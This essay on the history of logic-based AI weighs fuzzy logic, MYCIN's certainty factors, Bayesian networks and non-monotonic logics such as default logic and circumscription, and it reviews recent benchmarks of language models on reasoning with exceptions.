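In fuzzy logic, if A has the value 0.6 and B has 0.4, "A and B" has 0.4. When every value is 0 or 1, the rules give the same answers as two-valued logic. Fuzzy logic is truth-functional, which means the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. Evaluating "A and B" therefore takes little computation, because a program doesn't need any information about how A and B are related.

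Some familiar laws fail, however. If "he is tall" has the value 0.5, then so does "he is tall and he is not tall", which is false in two-valued logic. A defender of fuzzy logic can reply that this is a fair description of a borderline case, but a critic can object that nobody is both tall and not tall, even at a borderline height.

Two-valued logic can often avoid degrees of truth by using measurements. "He is 183 centimeters tall" is either true or false, and is more informative than "he is tall" with a truth value of 0.7. Belle notes that two-valued formulas can also describe continuous quantities, as in "x is less than the square of y", and that engineers use solvers for such formulas to verify systems that depend on exact timing. Fuzzy logic is more useful when people state their knowledge in vague words, such as "if the room is warm, turn the heater down a little". In 1980, Zadeh looked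 back on his paper and listed industrial process control among its applications.

### Why probability needs more than the two numbers

Zadeh stressed that fuzzy sets are "completely nonstatistical in nature". A fair coin shows why degrees of truth and probabilities need different rules. For one toss, heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5. "Heads and heads" means heads, so its probability is 0.5. "Heads and tails" is impossible, so its probability is 0.

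| Statement about one toss | Probability | Smaller of the two values | Product of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads and heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| heads and tails | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

No truth-functional rule can give the probability of "A and B" in every case. Such a rule would have the inputs 0.5 and 0.5 in both rows, so it would give the same answer in both, but the correct answers differ. Multiplying gives the right answer for two separate coins because the tosses are independent. To find the probability of "A and B", a program needs information about how A and B are related as well as the probability of each.

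The example also shows that uncertainty is compatible with two-valued truth. The coin lands heads or it doesn't, and the 0.5 describes how confident someone should be before looking. A logicist can represent uncertainty by keeping two truth values and assigning probabilities to statements, so only vagueness gives a reason to change the truth values.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

The best-known early attempt to put numbers into a rule-based program was MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s. It diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. The project's account, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, reports that the physicians who supplied the rules kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The rules of DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford chemistry program, had drawn their conclusions without such qualifications.

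The team first turned to probability. Medical programs of the time usually assumed that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases, and that the symptoms were independent of one another once the disease was known. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) explains that these assumptions made the programs practical to build but were often wrong. To avoid these assumptions, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan gave each rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that represents how much the evidence changes belief in the conclusion.

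MYCIN combined these numbers by simple formulas. Along a chain of rules, it multiplied them. For conditions joined by "and" it took the smallest, and for "or" the largest, as Zadeh had. When two rules with positive factors X and Y supported the same conclusion, the combined factor was

X + Y(1 − X)

With factors of 0.6 and 0.4, this is 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.76. The second rule removes 40 percent of the doubt that the first one left.

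This is too high if the two pieces of evidence are correlated. If every patient with the first symptom also has the second, finding the second adds nothing, and the factor should stay at 0.6. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports, all based on the same telephone interview, that the Chernobyl nuclear accident had killed thousands of people. If each report had a factor of 0.6, the formula would combine the three into 0.936, even though there was only one source.

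Heckerman proved in 1986 that the formula is a version of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive certainty factor corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − factor). Factors of 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to ratios of 2.5 and about 1.67. Their product is about 4.17, which corresponds to a factor of 0.76.

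A factor of 0.76 does not mean that the hypothesis has a probability of 0.76. If the hypothesis started with a probability of 0.2, its odds were 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.17 raises the probability to only about 0.51.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This assumption is stronger than the one Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted to avoid. Heckerman illustrates the difference with an unidentified aircraft. Its speed and size may be independent once one knows its type. But "not a fighter" covers everything from small private planes to airliners, and the larger of these tend to be faster.

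MYCIN also handled conflicting evidence badly. It originally added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the first total to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one finding could cancel any number of others. In about 1977 the team changed the formula so that the same evidence gave about 0.99.

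### The alarm and the earthquake

Heckerman traces the other errors to the assumption that uncertain rules can work separately, as logical rules do. For example, if two lines are parallel, they don't intersect, no matter how one learned this or what else one knows. He uses a story about Sherlock Holmes to show that uncertain rules lack this property.

Suppose Holmes's neighbors call to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Under one rule, a ringing alarm is strong evidence of a burglary. Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set it off and hears on the radio that there has been one. This makes him even surer that the alarm rang but less worried about burglars, since the earthquake would explain the noise. MYCIN's method wrongly increases the degree of belief in a burglary, because the news increases the degree of belief that the alarm rang.

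A rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary would repair this case but not every case. If nobody had called about the alarm, news of an earthquake should not make Holmes feel any safer from burglars. Getting every case right would require a separate rule for each combination of telephone calls and news, and the number of rules would double with each new piece of evidence. Ordinary rules with exceptions raise a similar problem, because new information may make a previously reasonable conclusion unreasonable.

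### MYCIN against the physicians

Despite these flaws, MYCIN did well on the task it was built for. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared it with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis, selected by a physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs for every patient. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

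Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 recommendations without knowing who had made them, or that one of the prescribers was a program. They rated a recommendation acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, of 80 | Cases acceptable to most specialists, of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
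|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty members (range) | 34–50 | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65 percent, while the faculty members averaged 55.5 percent. It beat the best of them by only two ratings, and ten cases are too few for much confidence in the exact order. The specialists also disagreed among themselves. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of them did, but the other four wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The study is still good evidence that a hand-written program could match specialists on this narrow task.

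The result is weaker evidence that certainty factors were responsible for MYCIN's success, because Yu and colleagues did not mention them when explaining it. They credited the program's detailed and up-to-date knowledge, its reliance on experienced physicians' judgment, and its systematic approach, which meant that it never overlooked a rare disease.

In the same year, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, two members of the MYCIN project, tested the certainty factors directly by rerunning the ten cases with the factors in the rules rounded to coarser and coarser scales. The original scale had 1,000 steps. On the coarsest scale, a positive factor could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the results.

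| Steps from 0 to 1 | Cases with a different list of suspected organisms | Cases with different drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Fine gradations of certainty made almost no difference to the treatment MYCIN recommended, because many conclusions depended on a single rule, the chains of rules were short, and one drug often worked against several organisms. The experiment didn't test a purely two-valued MYCIN, since even the coarsest version kept a middle value and combined certainty factors by the usual formula. But if rigid truth values had been the main obstacle to good medical advice, going from 1,000 steps to five would probably have done more damage.

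The MYCIN team had known about the flaws in its formulas for years. Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital analyzed their hidden assumptions in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), and Shortliffe had made several of the same points that January in an internal memo that outlined five alternatives. The team never adopted the most promising one, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already performing so well.

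### Bayesian networks

In the 1980s some AI researchers returned to probability. Peter Cheeseman argued in 1985 that AI did not need new systems for handling uncertainty, because probability could handle it if understood as a degree of belief. Judea Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* then made Bayesian networks, also called belief networks, widely known. Shortliffe himself came to favor them. His paper with Heckerman, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, describes them as overcoming many of the limitations of certainty factors.

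A Bayesian network has a node for each variable and arrows that usually run from causes to effects. In Holmes's network, arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm". Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes.

Suppose that a burglary and an earthquake are independent, each with a probability of 0.01 on any night, and that the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them happens. The probability that it rings is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001, or 0.0199. If it rings, the probability of a burglary is 0.01/0.0199, or about 50 percent. If Holmes then learns that there was an earthquake, this falls to 1 percent, because the earthquake fully accounts for the alarm. If he hears about the earthquake but knows nothing about the alarm, the probability of a burglary stays at 1 percent. The network gets both cases right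 without anyone having to write a rule about burglaries and earthquakes.

Networks also let experts state their knowledge in the direction they find easier. MYCIN's method needed rules that led from symptoms to diseases, but Heckerman reports that physicians prefer to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom. That frequency is fairly stable, whereas the probability of the disease given the symptom also depends on how common the disease is and what else could cause the symptom.

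Bayesian networks also solve much of the memory problem that Harman saw in replacing beliefs with probabilities. A complete list of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries. If each variable has at most three direct causes, a network needs at most 240 probabilities. Computation is harder to reduce. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is at least as hard as satisfiability.

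### Objections to numbers

McCarthy and Hayes accepted in 1969 that a logical language would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events, but they opposed attaching a probability to every statement. Belle discusses their two reasons: people usually don't have the information to supply the numbers, and it is unclear how to assign probabilities to statements containing "all" or "some" in a way that reflects how strongly people believe them.

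The probabilities of individual cases don't determine the probability of a general statement. Suppose that each of 1,000 passengers has a ticket with probability 0.99. If the passengers are independent, the probability that all of them have tickets is about 0.00004. If they all came through the same ticket gate, the probability could be close to 0.99.

MYCIN's builders had trouble choosing the numbers for its rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reproduces messages from February 1976, when Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules with factors as low as 0.05. Clancey wrote that the team had "no sure intuition" about how 0.05 differed from 0.1 in practice. Jan Aikins passed on a Stanford professor's warning that East Coast specialists would probably not accept Stanford's numbers. The later rounding experiment suggests that rough estimates were often good enough, at least in those ten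 cases. But Clancey had pointed out that small changes mattered more below 0.2, where several weak pieces of evidence could together cross MYCIN's threshold.

Minsky instead objected that a number hides the reasons behind it. In his 1974 essay on frames, he considered a chess program that looks ahead, scores the positions it reaches and combines the scores into one number for each move. A low number marks a move as bad without recording why, so the program can't use it to avoid the same kind of mistake elsewhere. Minsky wanted a symbolic summary that could, for example, record that the opponent's knight threatens two pieces at once and suggest a reply. He accepted numbers for immediate decisions but thought they were a dead end for further analysis. The essay also includes a proposal by his student Scott Fahlman, though, who imagined using a numerical score to decide whether an object fits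 a frame and saw no need yet for anything more complex.

MYCIN's certainty factors support Minsky's objection. Most of them mixed probability with potential harms and benefits. Several organisms can infect a burned patient, but the rules gave extra weight to one of them, *Pseudomonas*, because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The program also treated a factor of 0.2 the same way whether it meant that the evidence raised the probability of a conclusion by a well-established 20 percent or that the rule's author was only 20 percent sure of any connection.

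The objection is weaker against Bayesian networks, because they store how beliefs depend on each other as well as the probabilities. When an earthquake is reported, the program can determine that the probability of the burglary needs revising. It can also keep its probabilities separate from the harm a wrong treatment would do.

### Logics with probabilities

A Bayesian network has a fixed set of variables, so Holmes's network applies only to his house, while a rule in first-order logic applies to every house. Researchers have therefore tried to combine logic and probability, beginning with the probabilistic logic that Nilsson published in 1986.

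In Nilsson's logic, a possible world is a way of making the basic statements true or false that does not contradict the given facts. Every statement is either true or false in each world. Each world has a probability, and the probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true.

When premises have probabilities, modus ponens can limit the conclusion's probability to a range without fixing its exact value. Suppose that A has a probability of 0.9 and "if A then B" has a probability of 0.8. The second statement is false only when A is true and B is false, so those worlds have a total probability of 0.2. The worlds in which A and B are both true make up the rest of A's 0.9, which is 0.7. In the remaining 0.1, A is false and B could be either true or false. The probability of B is therefore between 0.7 and 0.8. This partly answers McCarthy and Hayes, because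 the logic can use the probabilities people have and leave the rest unspecified.

Later languages gave up some of this freedom to make computation easier. In Markov logic, each formula has a weight, and a world that violates the formula becomes less probable without becoming impossible. If a formula has a weight of 2, each violation divides the world's probability by about 7.4 compared with an otherwise equal world. ProbLog adds probabilities to the facts of a logic program. Belle gives this program for two coins:

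0.5::heads1.
0.6::heads2.
twoHeads :- heads1, heads2.

The first coin is fair and the second lands heads 60 percent of the time. The last line says that "twoHeads" is true if both coins land heads. There are four possible worlds:

| First coin | Second coin | Probability | twoHeads |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | true |
| heads | tails | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | false |
| tails | heads | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | false |
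| tails | tails | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | false |

"twoHeads" is true only in the first world, so its probability is 0.3. The same method gives the right answers for a single coin. "Heads and heads" is true in the world where the coin lands heads, and "heads and tails" is not true in any world. ProbLog avoids the mistake of combining two statements' probabilities directly because it adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which both statements are true.

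Both languages require the program to define a single probability for every statement, so they can't leave B's probability as a range from 0.7 to 0.8. Belle notes that other logics allow such ranges, but they need different methods of inference.

Adding up the worlds also takes a lot of computation. Two coins have four possible worlds, and 30 coins have more than a billion. Belle explains that inference in ProbLog, Markov logic and Bayesian networks all reduces to weighted model counting, an extension of the problem that SAT solvers address. A SAT solver can stop at the first solution, but a model counter has to find the total weight of all of them. Counters exploit structure in the formula, as SAT solvers do, and approximate methods can save more time. Even so, using probabilities to avoid the rigidity of logic doesn't remove the combinatorial explosion, and often makes it worse.

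Some researchers conclude that the charge of rigidity rests on too narrow an idea of logic. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) says it is incorrect to assume that logic deals only in true-or-false statements, since the field also includes fuzzy and many-valued logics. That is true of the field, but the logic-based programs of the 1960s mostly used standard two-valued logic, so it doesn't answer the complaint that those programs were too rigid. Whether that complaint is right depends on whether more flexible programs did better.

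### Did graded values close the gap?

Symbolic AI had graded values long before neural networks overtook it. Zadeh published his theory of fuzzy sets in 1965. MYCIN was using certainty factors by the mid-1970s. Around the same time, researchers at SRI, a California research institute, gave their mineral-exploration program PROSPECTOR a method based on Bayes' rule. Bayesian networks were well known by the end of the 1980s, about two decades before the decisive shift to neural networks.

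These methods were useful. According to Heckerman, certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. Zadeh expected in 1980 that fuzzy sets would soon be a standard tool for systems too complex or ill-defined for conventional analysis. But adding numbers to hand-written rules did not enable symbolic programs to recognize objects in photographs or follow ordinary conversation. MYCIN could weigh a reported symptom such as a rash, but it relied on people to examine the patient, read the laboratory results and enter the findings.

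Fuzzy logic and certainty factors removed the supposed defect of rigid truth values, but logic-based AI still lagged behind neural networks. Rigid truth values were therefore at most one obstacle among several. This is stronger evidence for Vityaev and Mantsivoda's doubts about the second explanation than their own example of modal logic.

The test can't show that graded values are unnecessary, because most of these systems also depended on knowledge that people had written by hand. SAT solvers succeed with two values on exactly specified problems, but nobody has an exact specification of what a cat looks like in a photograph. Neural networks also use graded values because gradient descent needs an error that changes slightly when a weight changes slightly, which has little to do with vagueness or belief.

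## Rules with exceptions

Someone who calls logic rigid may be complaining about how it handles exceptions rather than about its two truth values. Most people who hear that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, then drop that conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Standard logic doesn't allow this because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. This limitation may have harmed logic-based AI more than the lack of values between true and false.

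### Monotonicity and the penguin

A logic is monotonic if the following holds for any sets of statements Γ and Δ and any statement φ:

if Γ implies φ, then Γ ∪ Δ implies φ

If a set of premises Γ implies φ, then so does Γ ∪ Δ, the set that contains everything in Γ and everything in Δ. In a draft of *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy traced this property to the nature of implication. Γ implies φ when φ is true in every situation in which all of Γ is true. New premises can rule out some of these situations but cannot add any, so φ is true in all those that remain. A proof of φ from Γ also remains valid, since it doesn't have to use the new premises.

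The argument works for any number of truth values. Suppose that in a fuzzy logic, premises imply a conclusion if the conclusion is fully true in every situation where all the premises are fully true. New premises can still only rule out situations, so this logic is monotonic too.

Rules about birds show why monotonicity is a problem:

bird(x) → flies(x)
penguin(x) → bird(x)
penguin(x) → not flies(x)

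Suppose a program has the rules that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly. If it learns that Tweety is a penguin, it can deduce both that Tweety flies and that he doesn't, and from this contradiction it can deduce anything. Limiting the first rule to birds other than penguins removes the contradiction. But ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings need exceptions too, and the program can then conclude that a bird flies only after proving that no exception applies, so if it knows only that Tweety is a bird, it can't deduce whether he flies.

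Minsky made the general point in his 1974 essay: "Each added axiom means more theorems, none can disappear." Adding axioms about which conclusions are irrelevant doesn't help, because the system still produces the unwanted theorems, along with statements about their irrelevance. His example was the rule that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C, which causes the same trouble as McCarthy's rule for "at". Minsky wanted to stop applying the rule after about three steps unless there was a good excuse to continue, but adding an axiom can't stop an old one from applying.

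According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essay was apparently the first to use the word "monotonicity" in print, and some logicists read its attack on logic as a challenge they could meet. In 1980, McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, and McDermott and Doyle published three different non-monotonic logics, in which new premises can overturn earlier conclusions. Byrne's library experiment suggests that people's everyday reasoning is also non-monotonic.

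### Pushing a painted box

Actions make exceptions even harder to avoid. Belle gives the example of painting a box blue and then pushing it, which illustrates two problems.

The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. The box is still blue after the push, but this doesn't follow from a rule that describes only where pushed objects go. A designer could add a rule that pushing doesn't change an object's color, then similar rules for its size, its weight and the color of the walls. With 100 actions and 200 properties, there could be nearly 20,000 such rules. Researchers have used this method successfully on quite complex problems, and it needs only standard logic. But it would be simpler to state once that things stay the same unless something changes them. That rule has exceptions, which depend on the circumstances. A $20 bill in someone's wallet will normally still be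 there after a trip to the store, while one left on the store's counter may not be.

The qualification problem is that no list of an action's preconditions is complete. To push a box, a robot must be strong enough and must not be holding something else, the box must not be nailed or frozen to the floor, and so on without end.

Designers can avoid both problems by assuming that the conditions they have listed are the only ones that matter. This assumption may be safe in a factory, where someone controls what can happen, but it is less safe on a street or in a kitchen.

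### Default logic

Reiter's default logic keeps the formulas of standard logic and adds rules of a new kind:

if A holds, and nothing shows that C is false, conclude C

For birds, A is "x is a bird" and C is "x flies". A program that knows only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies. If it then learns that Tweety is a penguin, it concludes from the strict rule about penguins that Tweety doesn't fly. This blocks the default, so no contradiction arises.

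The definition looks circular because whether a default applies depends on what the program will not conclude, which depends on which defaults apply. Reiter's solution amounts to guessing the final set of conclusions, applying the defaults that the guess doesn't block, and accepting the guess only if the result is the same set.

Suppose the only fact about Tweety is "Tweety is a bird", and the guess contains nothing about flying. Since the guess doesn't contain "Tweety does not fly", the default applies and adds "Tweety flies". The result differs from the guess, so the guess fails. If the guess includes "Tweety flies", the default produces the same set, and the guess succeeds. Reiter called a successful guess an extension.

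Some premises have several extensions. Suppose that by default Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so he is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. A cautious program accepts only what is true in every extension, so it leaves open whether Nixon was a pacifist, which seems right.

The same thing happens if "penguins don't fly" is also a default, though the result is less reasonable. Tweety the penguin then flies in one extension and doesn't in the other. People would prefer the more specific rule, but default logic doesn't rank rules by specificity, and adding such a ranking can make it considerably more complicated.

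### Minimizing abnormality

McCarthy's method, circumscription, uses ordinary formulas but considers fewer situations. The designer adds a predicate, "ab", for being abnormal:

bird(Tweety)
bird(x), not ab(x) → flies(x)
penguin(x) → not flies(x)

There are four situations in which all of these premises are true:

| Situation | Is Tweety a penguin? | Is Tweety abnormal? | Does Tweety fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
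| 1 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

In standard logic the premises don't imply that Tweety flies, because Tweety stays on the ground in situations 3 and 4. Circumscription uses only the situations in which as few things as possible are abnormal. Here that leaves situation 1, so we conclude that Tweety flies. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" leaves only situation 4, so we then conclude that Tweety doesn't fly.

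McCarthy compared this to Ockham's razor, the advice not to assume more things than necessary. He applied it to the qualification problem with the example of crossing a river by boat. A program minimizes the set of things that would prevent the crossing. Its rules may cover leaks and missing oars, but if it has no evidence of either, it tentatively concludes that the boat can be used. If someone later adds the fact that a fence runs down the middle of the river, which nobody would have thought to list, the same minimization gives a different answer without any change to the original rule.

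### The Yale shooting problem

Researchers hoped to solve the frame problem in the same way, by treating every change as abnormal and minimizing abnormality. In 1985, Steve Hanks and McDermott at Yale reported a simple case where this fails, and they published a longer account in 1987. McCarthy wrote that McDermott had invented the case as a challenge.

At the start, a man named Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits, and then shoots at Fred. Loading makes the gun loaded. Shooting a loaded gun kills Fred and leaves the gun unloaded. No rule gives waiting any effect. Two sequences of events fit these rules:

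| | Intended outcome | Unintended outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Fred alive, gun unloaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead, gun unloaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |

In the unintended outcome, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait, so the shot has no effect. Minimizing abnormality should exclude this outcome but doesn't, because each outcome includes a change that the other lacks. In both, the gun becomes loaded. In the intended outcome, the shot also kills Fred and unloads the gun, while in the unintended one, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait.

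In circumscription, one outcome is less abnormal than another only if its abnormal changes are some, but not all, of the other's. Each outcome here includes an abnormal change that the other lacks, so both are minimal and it doesn't follow that Fred dies. Default logic has the same problem, because it produces one extension for each outcome. Counting the abnormal changes would be worse, because it would select the unintended outcome, which has two, over the intended one, which has three.

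McCarthy's side replied quickly. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, from October 1986, reports that McCarthy's group had already produced two logical formalisms that handled Fred's death. It adds that the problem had taken only a few months to solve, though McDermott might be lucky and find one that would take years.

McCarthy's 1987 draft includes a solution by Lifschitz, which lists causes and preconditions explicitly:

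causes(load, loaded, true)
causes(shoot, loaded, false)
causes(shoot, alive, false)
precond(loaded, shoot)

The third line means that a successful shot makes "Fred is alive" false, and the last line means that a shot succeeds only if the gun is loaded. Another axiom keeps every property the same unless a successful action causes it to change. Lifschitz minimized causes and preconditions instead of changes. The smallest possible set of causes contains only the three listed. None of them involves waiting, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills Fred.

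Andrew Baker found another solution in 1989. He added axioms guaranteeing that a situation exists for every combination of properties, including one in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, whether or not the story reaches it. Shooting in that situation would kill Fred, so every outcome includes this abnormal change. Letting the gun unload itself during the wait therefore adds an abnormality without removing one, and minimization excludes it.

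McCarthy wondered whether anyone could write down a large body of common-sense knowledge in Lifschitz's system without "other unpleasant surprises." Later logics of action did produce some. Take the rule that a car's engine runs if the ignition is on and the battery isn't dead. When someone turns the key in a car with a good battery, the engine should start, but the rule would also hold if the battery went dead at that moment and the engine stayed off. Either outcome involves only one change besides the ignition. Researchers such as Hudson Turner dealt with this by building causation into the logic, since turning on the ignition can cause an engine to run, but an engine being off can't cause a battery to die.

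The encyclopedia lists 15 such test cases, including the Stolen Car and the Walking Turkey. McCarthy was right that the shooting problem had a solution, but the need for so many repairs gives some support to McDermott's complaint that every case requires its own detailed model.

### What exceptions cost

Defaults also make inference harder. An ordinary theorem prover can stop once it finds a proof, but a program that uses a default has to establish that no proof exists, for example that Tweety can't be proved flightless. In propositional logic, each such check is a satisfiability problem. In first-order logic, Church and Turing's result implies that no algorithm can always complete the check.

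Circumscription requires a conclusion to be true in every minimal situation. To check whether a situation is minimal, a program must search for one with fewer abnormalities, so it must solve one satisfiability problem inside another. Conflicts between defaults also multiply the possibilities. With 20 people who are both Quakers and Republicans, there are 2^20 extensions, or about a million.

Simple defaults can still require little computation. A database that finds no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna reports that there isn't one, although nobody has entered that fact. This is the closed-world reasoning that Stenning and van Lambalgen attribute to people, and here it only requires searching a list of flights.

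### Two separate defects

Default logic and circumscription can withdraw conclusions even though they have only two truth values, while the fuzzy logic described above has many truth values and can't. Having only two truth values and being unable to withdraw conclusions are therefore separate defects, and Vityaev and Mantsivoda's complaint about true and false covers only the first. "Birds fly" is hard to use in standard logic because it has exceptions, and "Tweety is a penguin" isn't vague at all. Probability can also handle the exception by making flight likely for birds and very unlikely for penguins.

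Non-monotonic logics existed three decades before neural networks decisively overtook symbolic AI, so monotonicity, like two-valued truth, was not the only obstacle. The evidence is weaker for monotonicity, because the first non-monotonic logics gave the wrong answer to the Yale shooting problem, whereas graded truth values worked roughly as their designers intended. By the end of the 1980s, probabilistic programs were clearly the better choice for many applications.

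### Exceptions and withdrawn premises in language models

Belle disagrees with a claim he saw on social media that non-monotonic reasoning was a wasted effort. He sees no evidence that any technique has provided a general solution to the problems it addresses. Many machine learning models can learn what is typical in their data and detect what is unusual, but he doesn't consider this a universal method. Tests of language models from 2025 and 2026 mostly support his view, although scores vary greatly between tests.

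*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models with yes-or-no questions about 20 patterns of default reasoning, including the penguin and Nixon examples. Many of the models dated from 2023 and 2024. On the uncontroversial patterns, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, was right 96.5 percent of the time. Models answered similarly when the questions were about invented kinds such as "zarpies", so they weren't just recalling facts about birds.

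But the models often failed to distinguish a reasonable conclusion from one that must be true. From "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", it is reasonable to infer that Chuck is cute, but it doesn't follow deductively. On questions of this form, the models correctly judged the inference reasonable about 80 percent of the time, but correctly judged it deductively invalid only 25 percent of the time. They may have read "cats are cute" as "all cats are cute", the same mistake a designer makes by writing "birds fly" as a rule without exceptions.

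Accepting a default is easier for language models than giving up its conclusion later. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave models facts one at a time, using made-up words, and asked after each one whether a conclusion held. In the default-reasoning cases where GPT-5.1 had answered yes and a new fact then defeated the conclusion, it correctly changed its answer only 3.5 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini recognized 95 percent of such facts as weakening the conclusion, yet gave the right new answer only 20 percent of the time.

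Extended reasoning almost eliminated this bias in another model, Qwen3-32B. Without it, the model was 67 percentage points more accurate on facts that supported its earlier answer than on facts that defeated it, a gap that extended reasoning reduced to about one point. Kirkpatrick and Sterken had found that asking older models to reason step by step usually lowered their scores, by an average of 11 points among the better ones.

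Models can also make the opposite mistake and abandon conclusions that still hold. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, studied what happens when someone withdraws a premise. One of their tasks is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B has both priority and the highest score. If the user withdraws the statement that B has priority, B is still the right choice.

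Ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, answered all these questions correctly at first. After a premise was withdrawn, they answered correctly 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should have changed, but 46.7 percent when it should have stayed the same. Writing a brief reason first raised the lower figure to 74.5 percent. Even a program that uses standard logic can get such cases right by deleting the premise and working out the conclusions again. In 1979 Doyle published a more efficient method, the truth maintenance system, which records the support for each belief and uses that record to revise beliefs.

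*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested models on a task close to circumscription. The models had to write a formula defining which things are abnormal, so that a set of default rules would fit the observed facts with few exceptions, and a solver checked the results. Among models that usually produced valid formulas, the strongest still allowed about 1 to 1.5 extra exceptions per small imaginary world.

Performance also falls as exceptions interact. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 problems in which arguments can defeat one another and further arguments can restore the defeated ones. A symbolic program determined the correct answers. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4 percent of the problems completely. Its score fell from 88.1 percent on the structurally simplest third to 76.5 percent on the most complex third. The test didn't include Claude or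 OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, which might do better.

Deveci and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using the symbolic program to grade its answers. The model had already scored above 92 percent on two older tests of reasoning with exceptions. Training raised its success on new ArgGYM problems from 20.4 to 53.3 percent. But on Belief-R, which tests whether models revise an earlier conclusion when new evidence requires it, the model almost never did so before or after training.

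## Hand-written knowledge and symbolic programs that learned

Some symbolic programs did learn, so the claim that logic-based AI declined because its systems did not learn is false if it means that none ever did. The first published collection of papers on machine learning appeared in 1983, and most of the programs it covered were symbolic. According to the *Review of Machine Learning*, the collection had sixteen chapters and a bibliography of 572 entries, with almost no mention of models of the brain.

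Two weaker claims could still be true. AI researchers may have treated learning as a side issue, or their programs may have learned rules built from concepts that people supplied.

### Why researchers wrote knowledge by hand

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated how long it would take to program a machine with an adult's abilities. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he thought, sixty people might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed building a simpler machine, like a child's mind, and educating it.

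Turing proposed that a teacher reward and punish the child machine, but he thought this could be only part of its education because each reward or punishment carries so little information. He thought the teacher should also be able to give the machine instructions in a symbolic language, and he considered building in a complete system of logical inference.

McCarthy shared the goal of a machine that learns from experience, but he first wanted one that could be told things. In the introduction to his paper on the advice taker, he explained that a machine could in principle learn any behavior by trying out behaviors at random, represented as neural networks, Turing machines or ordinary computer programs. He saw two difficulties with this. First, interesting behaviors are extremely rare among the possible ones. Second, a change that is small when a person describes it, such as following a new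 principle in checkers, may require a large and complicated change to the network or program.

McCarthy compared this to an animal whose genes were a set of blueprints. A random change to a blueprint would usually produce a wart or parts that don't meet, and hardly ever a useful new animal. A learner therefore needs to represent its behavior so that useful changes are simple. Sentences seemed to him the only known way to express abstractions, so he decided to build a program that reasons in sentences.

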